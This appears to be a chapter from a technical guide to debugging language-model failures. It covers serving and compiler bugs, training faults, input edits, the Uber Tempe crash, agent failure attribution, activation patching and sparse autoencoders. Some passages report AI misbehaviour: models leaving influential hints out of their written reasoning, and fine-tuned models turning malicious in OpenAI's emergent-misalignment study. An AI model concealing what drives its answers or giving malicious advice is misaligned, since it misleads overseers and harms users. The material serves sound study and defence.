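Engineers had already seen the third fault in December 2024, when the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0, and had added a workaround. They later traced the problem to a mismatch in precision. The models computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the engineers' code into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. In a simplified example, the most probable token has a probability of 0.3004. If a precise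 operation computes the highest value as 0.3004, but a less precise one rounds the token's probability to 0.300, the token falls below the highest value and is discarded.

Engineers reproduced the mismatch in a small program, which showed that the compiler was behaving as its settings allowed. On 26 August they deployed new token-selection code that avoided the mismatch. They thought they had fixed the root cause, so they also removed the old workaround.

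That exposed a fault in the compiler. The servers used an approximate search to find the most probable tokens quickly, and it was supposed to make mistakes only among unlikely tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the compiled search returned completely wrong results, which the workaround had been hiding. The failure depended on which operations ran before and after the search and whether debugging tools were switched on, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

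A second small program gave correct results on an ordinary processor and wrong ones on a TPU. Since the code was the same, the fault had to be in how the compiler translated it for the TPU. Anthropic sent the program to the compiler's engineers and switched to an exact search, which by then took little extra time.

Anthropic confirmed the compiler fault for Haiku 3.5 but had weaker evidence for Opus 3 and Sonnet 4. It relied on user reports consistent with the fault for Opus 3, and it undid the change for Sonnet 4 even though it could not reproduce the failure. All of this comes from Anthropic's own account.

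Anthropic's usual evaluations did not show the decline that users reported, partly, the company says, because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The first fault would also have been hard to detect. If an evaluation has 1,000 questions and 0.8% go to the wrong server, about 8 answers are at risk. Even if half of them turn from right to wrong, the score falls by only 0.4 percentage points. The score of a model that normally gets 80% right varies by about 1.3 points by chance between samples of that size. The company has since said that it will run evaluations continuously on the servers that customers actually use, which would also let it catch routing errors.

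Other obstacles were familiar from conventional debugging. The three faults caused different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, so the reports did not point to any one cause. Privacy rules limited the conversations engineers could read, making it harder to find a failing input. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change to the servers.

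The faults that made the model look worse to users were in routing, a setting and a compiler. Engineers found and removed them without interpreting any weights, because they could compare hardware, undo recent changes and shrink the failing code. Some strange behaviour comes from training, such as the frequent mentions of goblins that OpenAI investigated in its models. But it makes sense to check the ordinary code first, because engineers can read it and can often fix it quickly.

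A similar case followed in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again identifies three changes, this time in the product around the model. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, added an instruction to keep answers short, and introduced a bug in the code that manages conversation history. That code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, after an hour without activity, but it did so again on every later turn. Claude therefore kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users described it as forgetful and repetitive.

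The fault had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test. Two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce, one of which suppressed the failure in most sessions. Finding the root cause took over a week. The instruction to keep answers short had also passed several weeks of testing. Engineers discovered its effect when they removed lines from the system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every request) and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

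### Faults in the training program

If the code that runs the model is sound, the next place to look is the code that trained it. A mistake there produces faulty weights, but an engineer can still find and fix it as she would a bug in any other program.

A learning rate that is too high can make the loss grow during training. Suppose a model has a single weight w and a loss of w², so the best value of w is 0. The slope of the loss is 2w, and each training step subtracts the learning rate times that slope from w. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies w by 0.8, so w shrinks towards 0. With a learning rate of 1.1, each step multiplies w by −1.2, so w flips sign and grows in magnitude, and the loss grows with it. A monitoring program can easily detect that pattern.

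A wrong shape can be harder to notice. Suppose a programmer wants to compare 100 predictions with 100 correct values, but stores the predictions as a column and the correct values as a row. Common numerical libraries will subtract every correct value from every prediction without reporting an error, which gives 10,000 differences instead of 100. If the loss is the average of their squares, training pushes every prediction towards the average of all the correct values. The loss falls for a while and then stalls, which also happens when a task is hard.

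Older tools for finding such faults watch training for known symptoms. DeepDiagnosis looks for eight, and *Why deep learning needs its own debugging tools* explains that the tool suggests a repair for each. AutoTrainer uses rules about signals such as a loss that swings up and down or gradients that become extremely large or small. Other tools, such as DeepFD, learn from faulty training runs to classify new runs.

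These tools have trouble with transformers, the networks used in large language models, because many transformer faults leave the training signals looking normal. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (Jahan, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) describes one such fault in Diffusers, a popular library for image-generating models. To save time, the library can copy three sets of weights in an attention layer into one combined set and use only that set from then on, while the originals remain in memory. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, then attaches its adjustments to the originals, where they have no effect on the output. The run finishes without an error message, and the only visible sign of the fault is that the model behaves as before, so a developer could easily conclude that the model can't learn the task.

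DEFault++, a tool built by Jahan and colleagues, measures how each component behaves during training, for example how widely attention is spread over the tokens and how much each set of weights changes. It first detects whether a run is faulty, then identifies the component at fault, and then selects one of 45 root causes.

To train and test it, they inserted one fault at a time into seven small transformers, for example by swapping two sets of attention weights. They fine-tuned each faulty version and its correct counterpart five times with matching random seeds, and kept a fault only if the results differed consistently in the expected direction. With five pairs, that would happen by chance about 3% of the time. This filter removed 45% of the faults inserted into decoders, which generate text, and 18% of those inserted into encoders, which classify it. The resulting benchmark has 5,556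 examples, half of them faulty, and leaves out faults that do too little damage to show up in the test score.

Jahan and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of faulty runs that the tool catches. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The last row of the table, which is not from their paper, shows the score of a tool that calls every run faulty. This tool has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1.

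| Tool | F1, encoders | F1, decoders |
|---|---|---|
| DEFault++ | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| DEFault (its predecessor) | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| DeepFD | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| DeepDiagnosis | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| AutoTrainer | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Calling every run faulty | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Only one of the eight scores for the older tools beats the last row. Their designers built them for other kinds of network, and Jahan and colleagues had to adapt the two rule-based tools to the available measurements. Even so, a training run that passes these older checks could easily contain a transformer fault.

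DEFault++ does much better, but its figures come from a benchmark in which half the runs are faulty. On encoders, it catches 85% of the faulty runs but also flags about 21% of the correct ones. If only one run in ten were faulty, about 31% of the runs it flagged would actually be faulty.

DEFault++ also did less well on real faults. Jahan and colleagues collected 20 faults that developers had reported and fixed in public projects, and reproduced 11. DEFault++ detected 8 of those 11 and identified the right component for all 8, but it found the right root cause for only 4, including the fault in Diffusers. The benchmark models have at most 125 million weights, so the scores are weak evidence of how the tool would perform on models a thousand times larger. The researchers also did not test runs with more than one fault.

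An incomplete diagnosis can still help. In a trial with 21 participants, people chose the right repair in 57% of cases without the tool and 83% with it. In three of the four scenarios, the tool identified the right component but the wrong root cause, and people still did better with it in all three. But they only had to choose a repair based on a description of the problem, which is easier than finding and writing one.

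### A checklist for telling the faults apart

Companies that run many models have turned this kind of diagnosis into a fixed procedure. In 2023, Meta described HawkEye, its toolkit for diagnosing models that rank and recommend content. When an important product measure drops, engineers first use HawkEye to find which version of which model is responsible. They then check whether that model's inputs have changed and trace any suspicious input back through the programs that prepared it. If the inputs look normal, they compare the model's weights with those of earlier versions that worked, and examine the training data. Meta says the toolkit greatly reduced debugging time and let non-experts do some of the work.

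The following order suits a language model:

1. Save everything the run depended on, including the system prompt, earlier messages, model version, temperature, time and server.
2. Repeat the request in separate conversations under the original conditions, and estimate how often it fails. Use the formula above to decide how many runs to make.
3. List what changed just before the failures began. If the weights stayed the same, suspect the serving code, the settings or the prompt first, but check whether users have started to ask different things.
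4. Run the same weights on the same input in another way, for example on different hardware, with exact instead of approximate operations, or without the product around the model. If the failure rate clearly drops, look for a serving fault and try to reproduce it in a small program.
5. If the failure persists wherever those weights run, examine the training program. Check that the loss compares the right numbers and that the weights that training adjusts actually affect the output. Then test an earlier version of the model. If that version works, compare the code, settings and data of the two training runs. If it fails too, both versions may share the fault.
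6. If the training program did what its developers intended, treat the failure as learned behaviour, and look for its cause in the input, the network, the training data and the reward.

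## Narrow the cause from outside the model

After ruling out the serving code and the training program, an engineer can still learn a lot about a failure before looking at any weights or activations. She can change the input and see how often the failure still occurs, and she can read the records that the system and the model produce.

### Change one thing and count the failures

Suppose a clinic uses a language model to sort patients' messages into urgent and routine. One message reads "Sorry to bother you. I have had chest pain since this morning", and the model marks it routine in 18 of 30 runs. An engineer suspects that the apology makes the problem sound minor. She can test this with a counterfactual edit, which means changing one element of the input and checking whether the behaviour changes.

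She writes down the suspected cause, what counts as a failure and how many runs she will make. Then she deletes the apology and keeps everything else the same, including the system prompt, the model version and the temperature. She runs each version of the message 30 times in separate conversations, alternating between them so that any change on the servers affects both. With the shorter message, the model fails in 6 of 30 runs.

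The failure rate has dropped from 60% to 20%, a difference of 40 percentage points. An approximate 95% interval for a difference between two rates is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × sqrt(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

With p₁ = 0.6, p₂ = 0.2 and 30 runs on each side, the formula gives a difference of 0.40 ± 0.23, or 17 to 63 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. If the shorter message had failed in 14 of its 30 runs, the difference would be 13 points and the interval would run from −12 to 38, which is consistent with both no effect and a large one. She would need about 190 runs on each side to narrow that interval to ±10 points. The formula is unreliable when one version almost always or almost never fails.

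Deleting the apology also moved the chest pain to the start of the message, so the engineer can't yet conclude that the apology caused the failures. She tries a third version with no apology and the symptom second: "I am a patient at this clinic. I have had chest pain since this morning." The model fails on this version in 17 of 30 runs, almost as often as on the original. So it does badly when another sentence comes before the symptom, whether or not that sentence is an apology. Thirty runs are too few to rule out a smaller effect from the apology. But if the clinic had only stripped apologies from its messages, patients who began with their address would still have ended up in the wrong queue.

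If she tries 20 edits that make no difference, about one will still produce an interval that excludes zero, so she should repeat any promising result with fresh runs, and then on other messages. When the input is long and she doesn't suspect any particular part of it, delta debugging can find a candidate, as long as its test compares failure rates instead of single runs.

Practitioners already do some of this. In *Diagnosing Failure Patterns in Large Language Models*, Beekman (2026) watched eight of them use a diagnostic toolkit. All began by measuring a baseline, and they tested their ideas mainly by comparing runs. In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 people who build machine-learning systems and found that they overlooked certain kinds of fault in vision models and generally didn't use researchers' debugging tools.

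### Record what passes between the parts

The model is usually one part of a larger system. At the clinic, ordinary code might fetch the message, build the prompt, read the label in the model's answer and put the message in a queue. If the system saves what each part receives and passes on, the engineer can look for the first wrong record and examine the part that produced it. If the prompt contained only the apology, the fault is in the code that built it. If the model answered "urgent" and the message still went to the routine queue, the fault is in the code that reads the answer.

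She can also replace a wrong record with a correct one and run the remaining parts. If the message then reaches the right queue, those parts work for this input. But the best place for a repair is sometimes after the part that made the first mistake. Engineers should expect a learned component to make some mistakes, and the code that receives its output may handle them badly.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

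On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but it kept changing how it classified her.

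| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between not moving and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's way |
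| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its way |

Trained networks normally do the work of recognising objects in sensor data, so the wrong labels presumably came from the learned component. But the design also played a part. The NTSB says the system failed to recognise a pedestrian because it made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The system predicted paths using the kind of rules that engineers write by hand. Whenever an object's label changed, the system ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary, and it generally assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. So each time the woman's label changed, the system ignored the evidence that she was moving sideways across the road. Code that kept her earlier positions could have used that evidence whatever her label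 was.

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when only harder braking than the design allowed could have prevented the collision. Another rule suppressed braking for one second, without alerting the operator, because Uber feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the system still could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, and in that case the design called for it to sound a warning and slow the car gradually rather than brake hard to soften the impact. The car was travelling at about 39 mph when it hit her.

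The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so an engineer who searched only for error messages would have found nothing. With the records of labels and predicted paths, an engineer could identify several rules to change without retraining anything. Uber did change them, and its later software keeps an object's earlier positions when the label changes and no longer suppresses braking.

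According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through its software of September 2018. Uber reported that the new version would have recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. But that version contained more than one change, so the replay can't show which of them mattered. Replaying the data through the old software with one rule changed at a time would have come closer to showing this.

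As with the Therac-25, the software explained only part of the accident, and the NTSB also looked beyond it. Whenever Uber's system was driving, it switched off Volvo's own emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and was looking down for about five of the last six seconds. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely checked how the remaining one behaved.

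### Find the faulty step in a long run

An agent is a language model that works in steps. It takes an action, such as opening a web page or running a program, reads the result and chooses the next action. Some systems divide a task among several agents. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can fail silently, and that the consequences of an early bad decision may not show until many steps later.

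*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest step that, if corrected, would turn the failure into a success. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts read the logs and labelled the responsible agent and step. This took them 84 hours, almost half an hour per failure, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

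People find the step more reliably in shorter runs. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators labelled each of 486 failures. Their agreement on the step was 0.91 for customer-service-style tasks averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for programming tasks averaging 120, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Zhang and colleagues then tried three ways of having GPT-4o find the agent and the step. It read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it identified a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. The table averages each method's results with and without GPT-4o being given the correct answer to the original task. The "generated" systems are teams of agents assembled by an algorithm, with logs of at most ten steps. The "hand-built" system is Magentic-One, whose logs have up to 130 steps.

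| Method | Right agent, generated | Right step, generated | Right agent, hand-built | Right step, hand-built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53% | 13% | 54% | 4% |
| Step by step | 31% | 20% | 34% | 8% |
| Halving the log | 37% | 20% | 44% | 7% |
| Random choice | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |

The paper's headline figures, 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step, come from different methods. No method identified the step much more often than guessing would. Halving works well on a version history because the engineer can test the middle version, but here the model had to guess which half contained the mistake. On the longest logs, all three methods found almost no decisive steps. They were more useful in aggregate. Each correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in Magentic-One, which could help a team decide which agent to improve first.

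GPT-4o is now an old model, and later work has improved on these results. *AgenTracer* trained a small model on failures produced by replaying runs and planting faults, and it beat much larger models on Who&When by up to 18%. But *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that every method it compares is still much worse at identifying the step than at identifying the agent.

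Newer datasets often contain deliberately inserted errors, so their location is known. *Who&When Pro* is built by replaying the beginning of a successful run exactly, inserting one error and letting the agent continue. Only the runs that then fail are kept, which gives 12,326 failures with a known cause, according to *ReCast* (2026). In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested three general models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3) on 311 of these failures, all from an agent that plays a text game in 30 steps. The models found the right step in 56% to 59% of the failures.

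That may be less progress than it seems, because a planted error can be recognisable from its wording alone. Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier that scores the words of one step at a time, without seeing the task or any other step. It found the planted error in all 311 runs. In 310 of them, the agent's written reasoning also stopped at the planted error, because of how the dataset's creators resumed the run. Xu and Gao also trained models on the dataset's labels, and these scored almost 100%. When they added plausible reasoning to the later steps, these models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while those of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 fell by at most 9.

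Failures that agents produce on their own are a better guide to everyday debugging than planted errors. Xu and Gao had 55 of these natural failures from another dataset, AFTraj. The classifier that reads single steps was right on 66% of AFTraj's planted errors but only 20% of its natural ones. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each found the right step in 55% of the natural failures. An engineer can use a model like these to suggest where to start reading, but it will often be wrong.

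Many logs contain only what each agent wrote, not what it had read beforehand. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes TraceElephant, a dataset that also stores the context each agent received at every step. With that context, an engineer can tell whether an agent misread a correct message or received a wrong one.

### Replay the run from the suspected step

Even a careful reading of a log can't distinguish a cause from something that merely happened in the same run. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) gives an example from a safety benchmark in which agents encounter malicious instructions. Responses from online services carried the instruction in 84.6% of the tasks and 84.9% of the successful attacks, so the second figure doesn't show that service responses are especially dangerous.

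Pakhomov and Nijkamp want anyone who blames an agent's history for a fault to test that explanation by experiment. The engineer saves the system's complete state just before the agent's next decision, changes only the part of the history she suspects, and lets the agent continue. She then compares several such continuations with several from the unchanged history. One experiment they describe moved a wrong claim, with every character unchanged, from the model's own reasoning into a message from a user, a tool or a memory. The models then explicitly corrected the claim more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points.

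Editing the history doesn't undo what the agent did. If the agent deleted a file in step 5, removing step 5 from the log leaves the file missing. To measure the full effect of that step, an engineer also has to restore the file or restart from step 4. The ChainSWE benchmark compares repairs that start from different states of the code. Programming agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each repair from correct code, but only 36.5% when they inherited the code left by earlier repairs.

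A saved state can leave out information needed to reproduce a run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, and continued each one with a fixed program in place of a language model. The saved copies matched the originals by the researchers' own check, but the restored runs differed from the live ones in 9 of 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. The copies had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. Five restored copies always agreed with one another, so comparing copies wouldn't have exposed the problem. Once the researchers saved that position too, every restored run matched the live one.

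The differences never changed the task's final result, but the researchers didn't measure their effect on an agent run by a language model. Before trusting edited runs, an engineer should continue at least one restored run without edits and compare it with the original. If the model's own output varies, she should instead compare how often each outcome occurs across many continuations.

### Written reasoning as a log

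Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer or act. An engineer can read it much like the messages a programmer adds to a program to follow its progress. In the text-game failures, one agent wrote that a book was ready to be placed, although an earlier step showed that the book wasn't there. Anyone who reads both steps can see the mistake. When Xu and Gao removed the reasoning from the logs, the three general models found the right step 42 to 46 percentage points less often. The drop may be smaller for natural failures, because the planted errors were mostly visible in the reasoning.

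Written reasoning is a less reliable record than a programmer's log messages. A log message prints a variable's actual value, whereas a model generates its reasoning in the same way as any other text and may omit things that affected the answer. Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and selecting the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer to the one it suggested. The hint was a cause of the answer in those cases, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25% of them and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models may have different rates, and a hint in a quiz question is a simpler influence than most causes of real failures.

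If the clinic's model writes that the patient "doesn't seem worried", the engineer has a hypothesis she can test by editing the message. The order of the sentences may be the cause even if the reasoning never mentions it, and only the edited runs would reveal that.

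## Locate the parts of the network that cause the failure

The clinic's engineer edited messages and found that the model often marks chest pain as routine when another sentence comes before the symptom. She can't tell from those edits which part of the network produces the mistake. If she has the model's weights, she can look for that part with the same kind of experiment, changing one internal value instead of one sentence and checking whether the answer changes.

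### Copy an activation from a good run into a failing one

Activation patching means replacing an activation in one run of a model with the activation from the same place in another run. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs. In the first, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations. In the second, it processes "The Colosseum is in". In the third, it processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces one activation with its saved value from the first run. If the model now answers "Paris", that activation matters for the answer.

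At the clinic, the good prompt is the message without the apology, and the failing prompt is the original message. Suppose the model answers with a single token, "urgent" or "routine", and the temperature is 1. The engineer can read the probability of each label from a single run instead of sampling 30 answers. Suppose the probability of "urgent" is 0.8 for the good prompt and 0.4 for the failing one. She reruns the failing prompt, replacing the output of one attention head, one of several that work separately in each attention layer, with that head's output from the good run. Because the two messages differ in length, she patches only at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chooses its label. The probability of "urgent" rises from 0.4 to 0.7.

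Researchers usually measure the effect in logits, the scores a network gives to tokens before they become probabilities. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, and the share of the good behaviour that a patch restores is

restored share = (D_patched − D_failing) / (D_good − D_failing)

where D is the logit of "urgent" minus the logit of "routine". Here D_good is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, D_failing is ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41 and D_patched is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. The patch restores 1.26/1.80, or 70%.

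*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends this measure because the parts of a language model mostly add to its logits. Adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. But the measure can mislead. If a patch merely damaged the model so badly that it chose between the labels at random, D would be 0 and the restored share would be 0.41/1.80, or 23%, so the engineer should also check the probability of each label.

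She also has to decide where to patch. If she copies the final layer's output at the last token, she will restore the good answer completely and learn nothing, because that output determines the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with large pieces, such as everything computed up to a given layer, and then testing smaller ones. To test whether one part affects another directly, she can use path patching, which changes only what the first part passes to the second.

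### What a successful patch shows

Patching can locate only the parts of the network that handle what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a prompt about the Colosseum. Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that handle the landmark, while patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates those that handle the language. The clinic's two messages differ in politeness, length and the position of the symptom, so the engineer should repeat the experiment with pairs that differ in only one of these.

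The direction of copying matters too. Suppose two parts, A and B, both have the right value in the good run and the wrong value in the failing run. The result depends on whether the model needs both of them or only one:

| What the model needs | Copy one good value into the failing run | Copy one failing value into the good run |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | No effect, because the other part is still wrong | The good answer disappears |
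| Either A or B | The good answer returns | No effect, because the other part still works |

Copying values from the good run into the failing run tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying values from the failing run into the good run tests whether the part is necessary for it. An engineer who runs only one of these tests can miss parts that matter.

Some networks also contain backup parts, which become active when another part stops working. Heimersheim and Nanda cite research in which backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, removing a head that normally adds 2 to the logit difference would lower the difference by only 0.6, so an engineer would underestimate the head's contribution.

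The part that restores the answer may not be where the mistake began. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". Restoring only the neuron's saved value brings the answer back even if the head is still wrong, because that value already reflects the head's correct output. The engineer still has to find where the mistake began, just as Zeller's programmer, after finding a zero in the array, still had to find what put it there.

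### Ablation and the choice of baseline

Ablation removes a part's contribution by overwriting its activation with a fixed value. It needs no second prompt, but it disturbs everything the part does. If removing a head makes the clinic's model fail more often, the head may help the model recognise urgent symptoms, or may just help it read English.

The fixed value is usually zero or the average activation over many inputs. Zero has no special meaning inside a network. If an activation normally lies between 5 and 6, setting it to zero creates a state the later layers have never processed, and any failure that follows may come from that. The average usually disrupts the network less.

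The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Earlier research used random noise to corrupt the subject of each prompt and located factual recall mainly in the early and middle layers of GPT-2 XL. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on 145 pairs of facts and compared noise with swapping one subject for another. The peak effect measured in those layers was two to five times as high with noise. In a second task, where a model had to identify which of two people received a book, the two methods identified different attention heads. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the network's normal mechanisms, and they recommend swapping, but they don't claim that the results obtained with noise are false.

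Even patching with values from real runs can create an unnatural state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose all natural states lie within a circle of radius 1 around zero. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre. The paper also reports such departures in real models with several common methods. They are harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but they can also activate a route to the answer that the model doesn't normally use.

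Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting hidden routes in four language models. The routes stayed inactive on all test prompts, and the researchers could switch them off to see which interventions depended on them. One method searches for the most effective direction to patch. With the more visible kinds of planted route, 81% to 100% of its successes on a pronoun task relied mainly on those routes. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual range, but in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one deliberately restricted search. Checking whether neurons leave their usual range can miss cases where only their combination is unusual.

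*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends combining patching with ablation, new prompts and control patches of unrelated parts. If the clinic's engineer restores the good answer just as often by patching a randomly chosen head, she hasn't located the part that causes the failure.

### Why researchers use features as units

One neuron often responds to several unrelated properties, so researchers often patch or remove features instead of single neurons. They estimate the features' directions with a sparse autoencoder.

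They first run the language model on a large amount of text and collect its activations at one layer. Then they train a second, much simpler network on those activations. Its first half, the encoder, turns each list of activations into a much longer list of feature values, most of them zero. Its second half, the decoder, holds one direction for each feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's value and adds up the results. Training adjusts both halves to minimise

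loss = (squared difference between the original and rebuilt activations) + λ × (sum of the feature values)

where λ sets how strongly training discourages the use of many features.

The second term is needed because many combinations of features can rebuild the same activations. In the toy example with three features in two dimensions, the directions for "French", "dog" and "date" add up to zero. An English text about a dog gives the activations (−0.5, 0.87), which both 1 × dog and 2 × dog + 1 × French + 1 × date rebuild exactly. The first combination has the lower penalty because its feature values add up to 1 rather than 4. The researchers also fix the length of every direction at 1. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the feature values smaller, without using fewer features.

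The penalty also tends to make feature values too small. A popular alternative avoids this by keeping a fixed number of the largest values for each token and setting the rest to zero. OpenAI used this type for GPT-4o, with 2.1 million features and at most 64 active per token, and trained it on activations from 136 billion tokens.

The autoencoder learns its features without labels, so researchers name each one afterwards, mainly by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. Barez and colleagues report that 10% to 50% of the features in a poorly tuned autoencoder may almost never activate. A feature for words that start with "s" may stay inactive on "short" because a separate feature for that word activates instead. Two autoencoders trained on the same data with different random seeds often share fewer than half of their features. A feature is therefore a useful unit for experiments,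 but another analysis of the same network may not find it.

### Estimate many effects at once

Testing 2.1 million features one by one on a single prompt takes 2.1 million runs, or 58 hours at a tenth of a second per run. Gradient attribution estimates every feature's effect with one forward and one backward pass through the network.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, use the following estimate for the effect of removing a feature:

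estimated change in L = −(g·d)((a − ā)·d)

- L is the loss for one particular answer, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it.
- a is the list of activations at one token of the prompt, in the chosen layer.
- ā is the average of those activations over many prompts.
- d is the feature's direction, with length 1.
- g is the gradient of L with respect to a, which lists how fast L rises as each activation rises.

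The dot means multiplying the matching numbers of two lists and adding the products. (a − ā)·d is how far the feature is above its average, and g·d is how fast the loss rises as the feature gets stronger. "Removing" the feature means setting it back to its average, which moves the activations along d by −(a − ā)·d. Multiplying this by the slope g·d gives the formula.

If d = (1, 0), a = (3, 1), ā = (1, 1) and g = (−0.4, 0.2), then a − ā = (2, 0), so the feature is 2 above its average. The slope g·d is −0.4, so removing the feature would raise the loss by about −(−0.4)(2) = 0.8. This would multiply the probability of the answer by about e^(−0.8) ≈ 0.45, so the feature contributed substantially to the answer.

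For the direction (0, 1), the slope is 0.2, so strengthening the direction would make the answer less likely. But the direction is already at its average, so the estimate is 0. Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out that the gradient alone finds features that could influence an answer, while attribution finds those that were also active and so may have influenced it.

The estimate assumes that the slope stays roughly the same between the feature's current value and its average. Suppose strengthening the first feature lowers the loss by 0.4 per unit until the feature reaches 2 and has no further effect after that. At the current value of 3, the slope is 0, so the formula gives 0. But setting the feature back to its average of 1 would raise the loss by 0.4. One fix is to average the slope over several points between 3 and 1. The slope is −0.4 on half of that range and 0 on the other half, so the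 average is −0.2. Multiplying this by the change in the feature, −2, gives the correct 0.4. This method takes more calculations and still doesn't show how two features act together. If either alone is enough to produce the answer, both may get a low score.

### Compare a model before and after harmful training

Earlier research had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, a fault called emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., June 2025) showed that fine-tuning on bad advice has the same effect. The researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned separate models on correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment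 generalization* (2025), a user asked a model trained on wrong advice about cars for ten ways to make money quickly, and its first suggestion was to rob a bank.

The researchers measured the fault with 44 questions, using GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was malicious or promoted something illegal or unethical. They then looked for its cause in the middle layer:

1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the 44 questions and calculated how much each feature's average activation had changed.
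2. They ranked the features by their average increase over nine misaligned models and kept 1,000 of the 2.1 million.
3. They steered the original model with each of these, adding the feature's direction to the activations at every token, and counted the malicious answers.
4. They took the 40 features with the strongest effect and steered with each at increasing strengths, as long as no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. They kept the ten that caused the most misalignment.
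5. They subtracted the same ten directions in the fine-tuned models and checked whether the answers improved.

The strongest feature, which they called the "toxic persona", was most active in the pretraining text on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it was most active when users told the model to play a character without rules. Adding it made the original model malicious, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less malicious. The increase in its activation also separated all the misaligned models from the well-behaved ones in the main comparison. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm or satire.

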